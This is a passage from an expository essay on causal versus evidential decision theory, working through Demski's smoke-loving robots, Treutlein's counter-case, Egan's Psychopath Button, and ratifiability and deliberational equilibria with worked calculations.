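Suppose smoke-lovers also smoked only when exploring. Smoking would then reveal nothing, so a smoke-lover would score smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, as under CDT, and would start smoking on purpose. But if all smoke-lovers smoked on purpose, almost all smokers would be smoke-lovers and almost no abstainers would be. Smoking would then score about −90 and abstaining about 0, so a smoke-lover would abstain. The only stable pattern is for smoke-lovers to smoke just often enough that the two acts score the same. Demski imagines that a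 little noise in the robots' calculations then determines which act they choose.

### How often do the EDT robots smoke?

One commenter on the essay worked this out and checked the answer with a simulation. Let n be the proportion of robots that are smoke-lovers and p the probability that a smoke-lover smokes. By Bayes' theorem,

P(smoke-lover | smoke) = pn / (pn + ε(1 − n))

P(smoke-lover | abstain) = (1 − p)n / ((1 − p)n + (1 − ε)(1 − n))

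The hunter destroys all and only the smoke-lovers, so these are also the probabilities of destruction. For a smoke-lover,

V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smoke)

V(abstain) = −100 × P(smoke-lover | abstain)

The two acts tie when P(smoke-lover | smoke) is exactly 0.1 higher than P(smoke-lover | abstain), because a 10% chance of destruction cancels the pleasure of smoking.

Write p as kε, so that k is the number of times more often smoke-lovers smoke than they would by exploring alone. If ε is tiny, nearly every robot abstains, so abstaining reveals almost nothing and P(smoke-lover | abstain) is about n. The ε cancels from the other probability, and the tie requires

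kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

Solving for k gives

k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

When half the robots are smoke-lovers, k = 1 + 1 / (4.5 − 2.5) = 1.5. If non-smoke-lovers smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. That small difference raises a smoker's probability of being a smoke-lover from 0.5 to 0.6, so smoking and abstaining both score −50.

This formula works for n below 0.9. Above 0.9, smoking couldn't raise the probability of destruction by 0.1 even if it proved that the robot was a smoke-lover, as long as abstaining revealed nothing. So smoke-lovers smoke much more often, until abstaining becomes evidence that a robot isn't one of them. With ε tiny, practically every smoker is now a smoke-lover, and smoking scores −90. For abstaining to score the same,

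(1 − p)n / (1 − pn) = 0.9

which gives

p = 10 − 9/n

If 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, they smoke about 53% of the time.

The hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, leaving it with −90 if it has smoked and −100 if it hasn't. In the fifty-fifty population, EDT therefore leaves nearly every smoke-lover 10 worse off than CDT would, so the complaint that causal decision theorists end up poorer than their rivals doesn't apply here.

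Demski mainly wanted to know whether an EDT agent could avoid the mistake by choosing a policy as soon as it is built, before it learns anything. That helps in some other decision problems, but these robots already know as little as they can about their values, so they have no earlier state of ignorance to choose from. A commenter suggested that the robots could instead adopt a policy of switching to CDT and using their real utility functions. Demski replied that non-smoke-lovers would object. A non-smoke-lover thinks it might be a smoke-lover, in which case its CDT successor would smoke, and it assigns −1 to that. It would rather give its successor a utility function that places no value on smoking. But doing so would be evidence about its own values, so choosing a successor would raise the original problem again.

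### How much self-ignorance does the case need?

Another commenter tried to show that EDT could go wrong in a more sensibly designed agent. The agent is considering a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, and it initially gives success a probability of 0.5. For a cost of 10 it can run a computation that will change this probability to either 0.01 or 0.99. Under CDT it should run the computation and try only if the answer is 0.99, which scores

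0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5

Trying without running the computation scores −450. The commenter argued that EDT would favour trying straight away. If the agent always ran the computation, it would try only after getting the answer 0.99, so trying would be evidence that success was likely.

Demski answered that an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it hasn't run the computation, so trying isn't good news. The commenter came to agree that the example was mistaken, but still found it useful for showing how badly designed an agent has to be before the two theories disagree.

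In *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, written later the same year, Demski uses a version of the tickle defence to explain why it matters so much that the robots can't introspect. If a robot knew in advance how likely it was to smoke, and nothing else affected the act, it would learn nothing more about its values by smoking, so both theories would give smoking the same score. Demski doubts that advanced AIs will face a fundamental barrier to this kind of self-knowledge, and *CDT=EDT?* describes a series of arguments that the theories coincide in the cases of most interest. Demski acknowledges that philosophers have distinguished the theories because, like Lewis, they want one that applies even when introspection fails. But unlike the robots, people usually know something about their own values, so the case exaggerates how much harm EDT would do to someone like Ruth.

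### Treutlein's counter-case

In *All of Johannes Treutlein's Comments + Replies*, Treutlein changes the payoffs to show that CDT can go wrong with the same robots. The robots no longer care whether the hunter destroys them. A smoke-lover gains 10 from the pleasure of smoking, but then becomes terribly sick and loses 100 unless the hunter destroys it first. A non-smoke-lover hates smoking in any case.

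| Robot | Act | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | Smoke | +10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover | Smoke | −100 | −100 |
| Non-smoke-lover | Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The hunter still destroys every smoke-lover, so smoking would in fact be worth 10 to each of them. But under CDT, a smoke-lover with a credence of 0.5 that it is one calculates

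U(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

Abstaining scores 0, so it abstains. Under EDT, it takes into account that non-smoke-lovers have no reason to smoke, whatever they believe about the hunter. If it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it:

V(smoke) ≈ 1 × 10 + 0 × (−90) = 10

So it smokes, and gets the 10 that it would have missed under CDT.

A CDT smoke-lover with credence n that it is a smoke-lover gives smoking a score of 10n − 90(1 − n), or 100n − 90, so it smokes only if n is above 0.9. Changing the theory's details might not help much. Treutlein suspects that unless an agent is certain from the start that it is a smoke-lover, CDT will wrongly have it abstain for some payoffs.

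EDT's success isn't guaranteed either. The calculation assumes that smoke-lovers smoke on purpose. If they smoked only when exploring, smoking would reveal nothing and would score −40 under EDT too, so they would keep abstaining. That pattern is just as stable as the one where they all smoke. In a fifty-fifty population, smoking scores above 0 under EDT only if smoke-lovers smoke more than nine times as often as non-smoke-lovers. So an EDT robot needs the right expectations about how robots like it behave, and it can't get them from the payoffs alone.

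Demski called the counter-case excellent and looked for a rule that would get both cases right, first by comparing the gains from each act and later by requiring a choice to be ratifiable.

### The magic sword

A forum user called Diffractor replied to Treutlein that the smoke-lover should abstain, and retold the case to make this easier to see. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, who may not know which they are. A magic sword guides any good person who wields it to do heroic things, which good people value at 10 and evil people at 0. It makes any evil person who wields it itch horribly for life, which everybody values at −100. Leaving the sword alone is worth 0.

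In Diffractor's table, a good person assigns 10 to taking the sword if he is good and −90 if he is evil. (The −90 seems to assume that an evil wielder would also do the heroic things, but would itch.) A smoke-lover assigned the same values to smoking. Suppose a good man believes that most people in the kingdom are evil. He has no other evidence about himself, so he should think that he is probably evil too. Picking up the sword then looks foolish, and CDT recommends against it. If he thought that more than nine people in ten were good, the sword would be worth the risk, and CDT would recommend taking it.

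Diffractor grants that a real person might learn he was good from a warm feeling, as in the earlier example. CDT would let him use that feeling as evidence, but the robots have nothing like it.

The retelling is persuasive, perhaps partly because readers mistakenly picture an evil man reaching for the magic sword. In Diffractor's story, an evil man gains nothing from the sword even if it doesn't make him itch, so he will leave it alone if he has any doubt about whether he is good. The people who take it deliberately are therefore good, and it does them no harm. The man in the story relies on the proportion of evil people in the kingdom, but the proportion among people who deliberately take the sword is quite different.

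A defender of CDT can answer that the man doesn't yet belong to that group. If everyone follows CDT and thinks the odds are even, good and evil people all leave the sword alone, and nobody learns anything from doing so. Taking the sword on purpose is evidence of being good only if good people are already disposed to take it. A man deciding from scratch can't assume he has that disposition, and if he follows CDT at even odds, he doesn't have it.

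The same payoffs seem to favour EDT when the story is about smoking and CDT when it is about a sword. This fits the warning in *How to not do decision theory backwards* against treating a strong feeling about a case as a reason for a theory. The essay quotes both Demski and Treutlein as examples of judging theories by whether they get cases right, and it recommends looking for the reasons behind each verdict. In Demski's case there is a very good reason, which is that abstaining protects nobody. In Treutlein's, the reason for smoking is that any robot that smokes on purpose will benefit, and the reason for abstaining is that the robot can't know it will benefit until it has made the choice. The reason for abstaining is weaker, because it shows that a CDT robot is doing its best with the evidence it allows itself, but not that it should allow itself so little.

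### Scoring by actual values and averaging over possible values

Treutlein thinks the robots go wrong in how they calculate expected utility, which is a problem for both theories. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is a non-smoke-lover, it multiplies the probability that it has a non-smoke-lover's values by a smoke-lover's utility. In Demski's case, the +10 for smoking and being spared belongs to a robot that enjoys smoking but isn't a smoke-lover, and no such robot exists. Treutlein describes the mistake as failing to condition two factors of the same product on the same knowledge.

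The robots are scoring by actual values. This means computing expected utility with the agent's real utility function, while its beliefs leave open which function that is. If S₁ is the possibility that the robot is a smoke-lover, S₂ the possibility that it isn't, and u the utility function it really has, the EDT version is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂)

Treutlein says that one would ordinarily use a different sum, in which each possibility comes with the utility function the agent would have if that possibility were true:

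V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u₁(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u₂(A, S₂)

Here u₁ is a smoke-lover's utility function and u₂ is a non-smoke-lover's. This method averages over possible values. CDT can use either sum by replacing P(S₁ | A) and P(S₂ | A) with P(S₁) and P(S₂). If a robot is certain which kind it is, the two methods give the same answer.

Averaging stops the act from revealing the robot's values. Nothing in the second sum depends on which utility function the robot really has, so smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers with the same beliefs calculate the same numbers and make the same choice. They also explore equally often, so smoking is no evidence that a robot is a smoke-lover. P(S₁ | A) is then just P(S₁), and EDT agrees with CDT. (This assumes that the calculation is the only route from values to act. If smoke-lovers were also more prone to lighting a cigarette by accident, smoking would still be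 evidence.)

In Demski's case, the averages are

smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5

abstain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

so every robot smokes. In Treutlein's case, smoking averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, against 0 for abstaining, so every robot abstains. The advice about the sword comes out the same way, as Diffractor thinks it should.

The disadvantage is that a robot that averages gives its actual values no more influence than values it merely might have had. In Demski's case, non-smoke-lovers now smoke and lose 1, which they would never do if they followed CDT and scored outcomes by their actual values. In Treutlein's case, smoke-lovers miss out on the 10 they could have had under EDT.

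Scoring by actual values isn't obviously a mistake, either. Ahmed, citing Paul Horwich, suggests that people couldn't apply the rules of decision theory without full information about their credences and utilities. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz calls this confused, because an agent can choose by its values without knowing what they are, as Ruth did when she chose a quiet evening. Demski's smoke-lovers do the same under CDT, and they choose well. So Treutlein's diagnosis explains how a robot's act can be evidence about its values, but we need a further argument to show that the robot ought to calculate differently.

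In the retreat example, both methods gave the same result because the numbers measured how satisfying the week would be, and Ruth wanted a satisfying week whatever else she valued. She therefore had the same utility function in every possibility. The choice of method makes a large difference if the 20 instead represents how much a lover of solitude values a week alone for its own sake, whether or not she enjoys it. If Ruth is such a person, her actual utility function gives buying 20 − 5 = 15 in every state, including the states in which she supposedly doesn't care about solitude. Buying is then right by her actual values whether her credence that she values solitude is 0.2 or 0.69, and noticing her inclination makes no difference. If she isn't such a person, buying scores −5 at either credence.

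If Ruth averages, she gets the earlier figures of −1 before she notices the inclination and about +8.8 afterwards, so evidence about her values can change her choice directly. If she instead scores by her actual values, the evidence matters only when those values are connected to something else she cares about, such as how satisfied she will be or whether a hunter is after her.

### The need for a common scale

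Another difficulty with averaging is that it adds numbers from different utility functions. In expected utility theory, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number leaves its preferences unchanged. Someone who values an apple at 1 and a pear at 2 has the same preferences between them, and between gambles on them, as someone who values them at 20 and 40. When a robot scores acts by its actual values, multiplying its utilities by 20 multiplies every act's score by 20, so the same act is still best.

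With averaging, the multiplication can change the answer. Suppose we multiply all the non-smoke-lovers' utilities in Demski's case by 20, so that smoking costs them 20 instead of 1 and destruction costs them 2,000. They would still make all the same choices between outcomes and gambles. But the averages are now

smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−20) = −55

abstain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

and every robot abstains. Any multiplier above 10 has this effect. The original result depended on the non-smoke-lovers' dislike of paying for a cigarette being weaker than the smoke-lovers' liking for it, and the preferences of the two kinds of robot don't establish that.

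Adding a constant to the utilities of one kind of agent is less of a problem here. If we add 1,000 to all the non-smoke-lovers' utilities, the expected utility of both acts goes up by 500 and the choice stays the same. It would be a serious problem if the act affected which values the agent was likely to have, because the constant would then add more to the expected utility of an act that made the agent more likely to be a non-smoke-lover.

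We could set the scale by treating destruction as equally bad for both kinds of robot, as the −100 in Demski's table suggests. We could just as well treat the smoking decision as equally important to both, and then smoking and abstaining would tie when half the robots are smoke-lovers. Neither assumption follows from the robots' preferences.

How serious this problem is depends on what utilities are. For a constructivist, a utility function just represents one agent's preferences, so there is no fact about how a smoke-lover's units compare with a non-smoke-lover's. A realist can say that desires have strengths, and that one robot's desire may really be ten times as strong as another's. *How to not do decision theory backwards* favours something like the realist's approach. It rejects the orthodox practice of deriving utilities from preferences, because it holds that how much people value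 things should be a reason for their preferences. But a realist still needs a way to compare strengths across two sets of values when the agent has only one of them.

In the original retreat example, Ruth could use satisfaction as a common measure because she wanted it whatever her other values turned out to be. But if she might value solitude for its own sake, even when it makes her less satisfied, that measure would leave out something she might care about.

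## What if deciding on an act would show that it is the wrong one?

People usually decide on an act before they perform it, and the decision can be evidence about their values. Since this evidence arrives before the act, an agent can apparently use it under CDT. But sometimes deciding on an act is evidence that the act would be a mistake. The agent then has a reason to change her mind, and changing it may give her a reason to change it back.

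### The Psychopath Button

In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) describes a man called Paul who can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Paul thinks the world would be much better without them. But he would far rather live alongside them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Pressing the button would be a sign that Paul is already a psychopath, but it wouldn't make him one. Someone willing to kill so many people presumably doesn't care much about others. Paul is therefore unsure about his own values, even though they determine whether the button will kill him, and his willingness to press it is evidence about them.

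Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, puts numbers on the case. Pressing is worth +10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and refraining is worth 0. Apart from not wanting to die, he doesn't mind whether he is a psychopath. If q is his credence that he is one, then

U(press) = 10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

so pressing is better than refraining as long as q is below 1/11, or about 0.09.

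Paul starts with a credence of only 0.01, so pressing scores 8.9 and looks like the better option under CDT. But suppose that deciding to press would raise his credence to 0.9. Pressing would then score −89, and he would wish he had decided to refrain. (Arntzenius prints −80, but his own figures give −89.) If he did decide to refrain, his credence would fall back to 0.01 and pressing would look better again.

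An act is ratifiable if it still has the best expected effects once the agent supposes that she has decided on it. Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable, because supposing that he has decided on one gives the other better expected effects. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable. Deciding to take both is also bad news, since it suggests that the opaque box is empty, but taking both is still better by $1,000, so the agent has no reason to change her mind.

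Egan gives a second case, the Murder Lesion. Mary is a good shot and is thinking of shooting her rival Alfred, but she knows of a brain lesion that makes people both attempt murder and miss. Hitting Alfred would be worth 10 to her, missing him −10, and leaving him alone 0. As long as she thinks she is unlikely to shoot, she expects she would hit him if she did. Once she decides to shoot, she has reason to think she has the lesion and will miss.

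### Deliberation as repeated updating

Arntzenius and Joyce both use Skyrms's model of deliberation to analyse these cases. As Paul leans towards whichever option currently looks better, he revises his other credences to match and compares his options again.

Let p be the probability he assigns to pressing. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 if he presses and, let us say, 0.01 if he refrains. Overall, then,

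q = 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.89p

and the expected utility of pressing is

U(press) = 10 − 110q = 8.9 − 97.9p

| Probability of pressing | Credence that he is a psychopath | Score for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| 1/11 | 1/11 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | −10.7 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −89 |

As long as pressing scores above 0, Paul leans further towards it, which makes him more suspicious of himself and lowers the score. When it scores below 0, he leans away and becomes less suspicious. He has no reason to move in either direction only when the two options tie, which happens when p is 8.9/97.9, or exactly 1/11. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11 as well. (The two figures coincide only because of the numbers in this example. Arntzenius assumes a credence of 0 given refraining, which would put the probability of pressing at 10/99.)

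Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that at least one such resting point, or equilibrium, exists in any problem with finitely many acts and states, provided that small changes in the agent's credences lead to small changes in how she updates them. He regards the step-by-step story as a crutch, because an ideally rational person would be at the equilibrium all along. On his view, which he admits is odd, Paul's decision just is his final set of credences about what he will do, not a decision to roll an eleven-sided die.

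The calculation relies on an assumption about which of Paul's credences stay fixed. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) illustrates the problem with the Murder Lesion. Suppose that 30% of people have the lesion, that 70% of them would shoot, and that 10% of everyone else would. The probability of having the lesion is then 75% for someone who shoots and 12.5% for someone who refrains. Mary's options tie when her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5. If she keeps the 75% and 12.5% fixed as she deliberates, as Paul did with his 0.9 and 0.01, she ends up 60% likely to shoot. If she instead keeps the 70% and 10% fixed, she ends up 40% likely to shoot.

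Joyce leans towards the second method because Mary has no reason to think the lesion affects her less than it affects other people. But he has no principled argument against the first. Both methods give Mary the same credence about the lesion, so the model is a better guide to what she should believe about herself than to how likely she should be to shoot.

### Does CDT tell Paul to press?

Egan thinks it would be irrational for Paul to press, and rejects CDT because he takes it to recommend pressing. He used to be a causal decision theorist, and he regrets having no other theory to offer. He objects that nobody should choose an option that she confidently expects to cause a worse outcome than the alternative. He compares Paul to someone who has heard from a reliable oracle that a rabid dog will bite her. She should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. If she instead tries to prevent the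 bite by poisoning her neighbours' dogs, she is ignoring her own evidence that this won't work.

In arguing against EDT, Lewis compared evidentialists to ostriches because they turn down something good to avoid learning bad news that they can't change. *Egan and Agents* uses the same comparison to support the objection, arguing that Paul would be the ostrich if he ignored the news that pressing would give him, because that news is about what pressing would cause.

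Joyce agrees that Paul should use the news, but denies that CDT tells him to ignore it. Under CDT, Paul must evaluate his options using his current credences, but he needn't act on the result immediately. He should act on it only if he has considered all the available evidence about what his acts would cause and the evaluation is consistent with his being confident that he will do what he judges best.

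Paul's score of 8.9 for pressing fails both tests. By the formula above, his credence that he is a psychopath can be as low as 0.01 only if he is sure that he won't press. Once he notices that pressing looks better, he has evidence that he might press, and so evidence that he is a psychopath. Schwarz argues similarly in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that if pressing were rational and Paul knew he was rational, he would expect to press, and then he couldn't be confident that he wasn't a psychopath.

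Joyce's requirement doesn't turn CDT into EDT. Paul is using his decision to work out whether the button would kill him. He isn't refraining in order to avoid being a psychopath, since refraining can't change whether he is one. Susan's decision to smoke could also be bad news, but it gives her no reason to stop, because smoking is better for her whether or not she has the condition.

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) thinks CDT can do without Joyce's additional requirements. The theory always recommends whichever act is best according to the agent's current credences. Before Paul has learned anything from deliberating, it therefore recommends pressing, but once he has decided to press, it recommends refraining. According to Armendt, Egan applies the earlier recommendation after Paul's credences have changed. Armendt also allows Paul to stop deliberating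 before he reaches equilibrium, because deliberation takes time that he may need for other things.

Armendt suspects that Egan's intuition comes from following the deliberation for just one step. Someone who thinks about Paul's decision to press sees that he is probably a psychopath and concludes that he should refrain. If they went one step further, they would see that deciding to refrain makes pressing look safe again.

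The stakes probably matter too. Paul expects to lose 89 by pressing if he has decided to press, but to miss out on only 8.9 by refraining if he has decided to refrain. Egan reports that nearly everyone finds it irrational to press the button, but that some people don't have a clear intuition about the Murder Lesion, where the loss from missing is no larger than the gain from hitting. With Joyce's percentages, Mary would expect to lose 5 by shooting if she had decided to shoot, and to miss out on 7.5 by not shooting if she had decided not to. If the intuition that Paul should refrain came only from stopping after one step, the intuition that Mary should not shoot would be just as strong.

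Ahmed also argues that causal decision theorists are committed to pressing the button whatever they say about deliberation. He isn't defending Egan. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argues that Egan's examples add nothing to the case against CDT, and that they refute it only if examples like Newcomb's problem already do. In his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which Schwarz discusses, Ahmed imagines a second button that also kills all psychopaths. Pressing it isn't evidence of being a psychopath, but it costs a small fee, say 1.

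If Paul could only press the second button or do nothing, he should press the button, since it scores 7.9. If he had to press one of the two buttons, then under CDT he should press Egan's, which does the same thing without the fee. Egan's button is therefore better than the second button, which is better than doing nothing, so Ahmed concludes that under CDT Egan's button must be better than doing nothing.

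Schwarz answers that the two comparisons rely on different credences. If Paul has to press a button, he should expect to choose Egan's and so be fairly sure that he is a psychopath. Egan's button then scores −89 and the other −90. These figures don't show that either button is better than doing nothing, which would score 0. This seems right. Ahmed's reasoning would work if Paul kept the same credences throughout, but what he should expect to do depends on his options.

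### An equilibrium does not say which act to perform

Once Paul reaches equilibrium, pressing and refraining both score 0. He has now used all his evidence, and CDT still doesn't determine whether he should press the button.

Joyce accepts this. He thinks Paul may rationally do either, and sums up his view in the slogan "Decision theory evaluates states of mind, not actions!" Armendt's practical advice is that an agent who sees she is heading for a tie can just pick. She can often see this after a step or two, even in complicated cases where the exact equilibrium is difficult to work out.

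It is hard to see how Paul could be about 91% confident that he will refrain if he is indifferent between refraining and pressing. Ahmed suggests that Paul would have to have given up his agency. Schwarz replies that someone who is indifferent between two haystacks can settle on one and then be confident that she will choose it. Once she has settled, though, she can be certain of her choice, but if Paul settled on refraining, pressing would look better to him. Schwarz's other suggestion, which fits Paul more closely, is that an agent in this position controls only how inclined she is towards each option, and that some process below conscious choice determines what she does.

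Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, raises two difficulties for treating the equilibrium as a decision. One is that Paul again regrets pressing the button when he sees his finger going down on it, because his credence that he is a psychopath then rises to 0.9.

The other difficulty is that being undecided can be worse than either option. Plommer explains this with a bet about two pets, Tom and Tim, who are brothers and so belong to the same species. You think they are equally likely to be cats or dogs. At even odds, a bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But you are certain to lose if you have to bet that Tim is a dog when Tom turns out to be a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom turns out to be a dog.

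Paul's indecision works in much the same way, because he is more likely to press in just those cases where pressing kills him. At equilibrium,

P(he presses and is a psychopath) = 1/11 × 0.9 ≈ 0.082

P(he presses and isn't a psychopath) = 1/11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.009

so leaving the matter undecided has an expected value of 0.082 × (−100) + 0.009 × 10, or about −8.1. Refraining for certain would have been worth 0.

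Joyce points out that letting a die decide doesn't help Paul. The way the die lands has nothing to do with whether he is a psychopath, and if choosing to roll it also tells him nothing about himself, his credence that he is one stays at 0.01. At that credence, any mixture of pressing and refraining has a lower expected utility than pressing outright, so the mixture isn't ratifiable either.

Plommer still tentatively accepts Joyce's account, on which the probability of 1/11 is what Paul is left with when he has used all his evidence, not something he chooses. But this doesn't change the −8.1. If Paul's credences are accurate, one in eleven people in his position will press the button, and nine-tenths of those who press it will die.

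Causal decision theorists can't dismiss these deaths the way they dismiss the wealth of one-boxers. People who press the button and die have killed themselves, and each would have survived by refraining. Most people who refrain also have something to regret, since they aren't psychopaths and could have pressed safely, but they lose much less. The equilibrium is a plausible account of what Paul should believe, but the tie between pressing and refraining leaves out a good reason to refrain.

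### Conditioning on the choice, then comparing acts causally

Demski reached a similar view while thinking about the smoking robots. Treutlein's counter-case had almost persuaded Demski to abandon CDT. In a follow-up to the original essay, Demski concluded that EDT treats evidence as influence, and that CDT avoids that mistake but also ignores the evidence.

Demski's example is an absent-minded football fan who cannot remember which team is his favourite. He knows that he nearly always picks the right team when he buys a souvenir on impulse. He would love a mug from his own team and hate one from any other. Suppose there are four teams, the right mug is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, and his impulse is right 90% of the time. Under CDT, each mug has a one-in-four chance of being right and an expected value of −5, so he buys nothing. Under EDT, whichever mug he picks has an expected value of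 8.

Demski suggests a rule that uses the evidence but still compares acts by their effects. The agent supposes that she has chosen A and updates all her credences on that supposition. She then uses the updated credences to score every act by its effects. A is acceptable if nothing else scores higher, or in other words if, for every other act B,

Σ_K P(K | A) · u(A, K) ≥ Σ_K P(K | A) · u(B, K)

Both sides use P(K | A). EDT would use P(K | B) on the right, and CDT before updating would use P(K) on both sides.

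The left side is EDT's score for A. Fusco argues in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that this agreement is quite general. Once an agent conditions on doing an act, her credences about what would happen if she did it equal EDT's conditional probabilities. The rule and EDT therefore differ only in how they score the alternatives.

If the fan supposes that he has chosen the red mug, it scores 8 and each of the others scores about −9.3, so the choice is acceptable. The same is true of every other mug. Buying nothing is acceptable too, because if he supposes that he has bought nothing, he learns nothing about his favourite team and every mug scores −5. Demski admits that the rule needs some further process to lead the fan to the right choice.

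In a second follow-up, Demski recognised that this was Jeffrey's ratifiability condition. Jeffrey had introduced it to make EDT behave more like CDT, while Demski had arrived at it by trying to give CDT some of EDT's advantages.

The rule works well for the original smoking robots. Suppose smoke-lovers smoke on purpose and the other robots don't. A smoke-lover then gets these scores:

| What the robot supposes | Score for smoking | Score for abstaining |
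|---|---|---|
| It has chosen to smoke | −90 | −100 |
| It has chosen to abstain | +10 | 0 |

EDT compares the −90 for smoking in the top row with the 0 for abstaining in the bottom row, so smoke-lovers following EDT kept trying to avoid the bad news. Demski's rule compares the two acts within each row. Smoking is better by 10 in both rows, so it is the smoke-lover's only ratifiable choice. For the other robots, smoking is worse by 1 whatever they suppose, so they abstain.

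In Treutlein's case, where smoking benefits only the robots the hunter will destroy, a smoke-lover has two ratifiable choices. If it supposes it has chosen to smoke, it can conclude that it is a smoke-lover, and smoking scores 10 against 0 for abstaining. If it supposes it has chosen to abstain, it may learn nothing about itself, and at a credence of 0.5 smoking scores −40.

The robot has the opposite problem from Paul, whose every decision gave him a reason to change his mind. Whatever the robot decides, it then has a reason to stick with that decision. If it decides to abstain, it therefore misses out on the 10 it could have had.

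Ruth also has two ratifiable choices before she notices her inclination. If she supposes that she has decided to buy the retreat, and treats that decision as she would treat a purchase, her credence that she values solitude is 0.52 and buying scores about +5.4. If she supposes that she has decided to stay at home, her credence is about 0.08 and buying scores about −3.5. Under Skyrms's kind of deliberation, her choice would depend on where she began, because buying looks better to her only if she already thinks she is at least 40% likely to buy. By the earlier figures she starts at about 28%, so she would end up staying at home. Someone just like her who started at 45% would end up buying the retreat, without any better evidence about how much she would enjoy it.

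### The smoke-lover that dislikes being one

When several choices are ratifiable, an agent needs a way to select one. Arntzenius recommends the equilibrium with the highest expected utility, and Schwarz also prefers the best equilibrium by some measure of goodness. This seems to work in Treutlein's case. A smoke-lover expects 10 if it is settled on smoking and 0 if it is settled on abstaining, so it smokes, which benefits it.

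Demski shows that the method can fail by changing one detail. Suppose that smoke-lovers would rather not be smoke-lovers, and assign −1,000 to being one. If a smoke-lover settles on smoking, it becomes certain of what it is and expects

10 − 1,000 = −990

If it settles on abstaining, it still thinks there is an even chance that it isn't a smoke-lover, and expects

0 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −500

The method therefore selects abstaining. But the robot is a smoke-lover whether or not it smokes, so it gets −990 if it smokes and −1,000 if it abstains. By abstaining, it gives up 10 to avoid finding out that it is a smoke-lover. The −500 for abstaining looks better only because it includes an even chance that the robot is not a smoke-lover, and abstaining does nothing to bring that about.

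Each of the two choices passes a causal test, since the robot can't improve on either by switching once it has settled on it. But the robot then chooses between them by asking which would be better news, which is the mistake CDT was meant to prevent. The dislike doesn't have to be as strong as Demski makes it. At even odds, any dislike stronger than −20 makes abstaining look better. A person could make the same mistake by turning down something she would enjoy because she would rather not be the kind of person who enjoys it.

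As Arntzenius describes him, Paul doesn't mind being a psychopath as long as he survives, so he isn't open to this mistake. If he did mind, the extra disutility would apply equally to pressing and refraining, and his options would still tie when his credence was 1/11.

Demski's remedy is for the robot to choose between the equilibria causally as well. Since it can't change whether it is a smoke-lover, it should hold that fixed when comparing the two acts. But it still has to decide which credences to use. At its original credence of 0.5, the dislike takes 500 off both scores, so smoking scores −540 and abstaining −500, and it abstains. If it uses the credences it would have after choosing to smoke, the scores are −990 and −1,000, so it smokes. To use all the evidence about its choice, it would already have to know what it was going to choose.

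Demski concludes that the problem of selecting an equilibrium, beyond the original problem of selecting an act, apparently has no good answer. The example rules out choosing the act that would be the best news, but it doesn't show how a smoke-lover could reach the better of its two ratifiable choices.

### When ratifiability makes CDT and EDT agree

Demski argues in the second follow-up that ratifiability makes CDT and EDT agree if the agent knows her own policy, meaning how likely she is to perform each act, and nothing else she cares about is correlated with which act she then performs. Each act must also keep at least a small probability, so that EDT can condition on it. P(K | A) then equals P(K) for every act A, as in the tickle defence.

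In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent will almost certainly take both boxes but has a tiny chance of taking one at random. The predictor can foresee her policy but not the random part. If she takes one box, that is due to chance, so it is no evidence about whether the million is there. Under EDT she should then take both boxes, as under CDT.

If the predictor can also foresee the random part, the theories disagree again. Taking one box is then excellent evidence that the million is there, however well the agent knows her policy, so EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. The theories can also disagree if a hidden cause acts after the decision, as it could in the popcorn case.

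Whether EDT and CDT agree in Paul's case depends on how he gets from indecision to action. At equilibrium he knows that he has a 1/11 chance of pressing. If psychopaths are no more likely than other people to end up pressing from that position, then pressing gives him no further evidence about himself. It scores 0 under both theories, which ties it with refraining. If psychopaths are more likely to press even then, and pressing would raise his credence that he is one to 0.9, pressing scores −89 under EDT. He should then refrain according to EDT, while the options remain tied under CDT.

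Demski proposes a further rule to remove the remaining disagreements. If learning that an event had occurred would change the probability an agent assigns to her own act, she must treat the event as an effect of the act. With a perfect predictor, she would have to treat the contents of the opaque box as an effect of her choice, so she would take one box under CDT, as she would under EDT. The rule does not affect the case of the smoking robots, because a robot that knows what it has decided would learn nothing more about its act from the hunter's list.

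Demski describes the proposal as far from watertight, and Paul's case gives one reason for doubt. If psychopaths are more likely to press the button even when they start out undecided, then learning that he is a psychopath would raise the probability that Paul presses. The rule would then have him treat being a psychopath as an effect of pressing. He would reach Egan's verdict that he should refrain, but only by believing that pressing could change whether he is already a psychopath.

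## Should an act be judged by the improvement it reveals?

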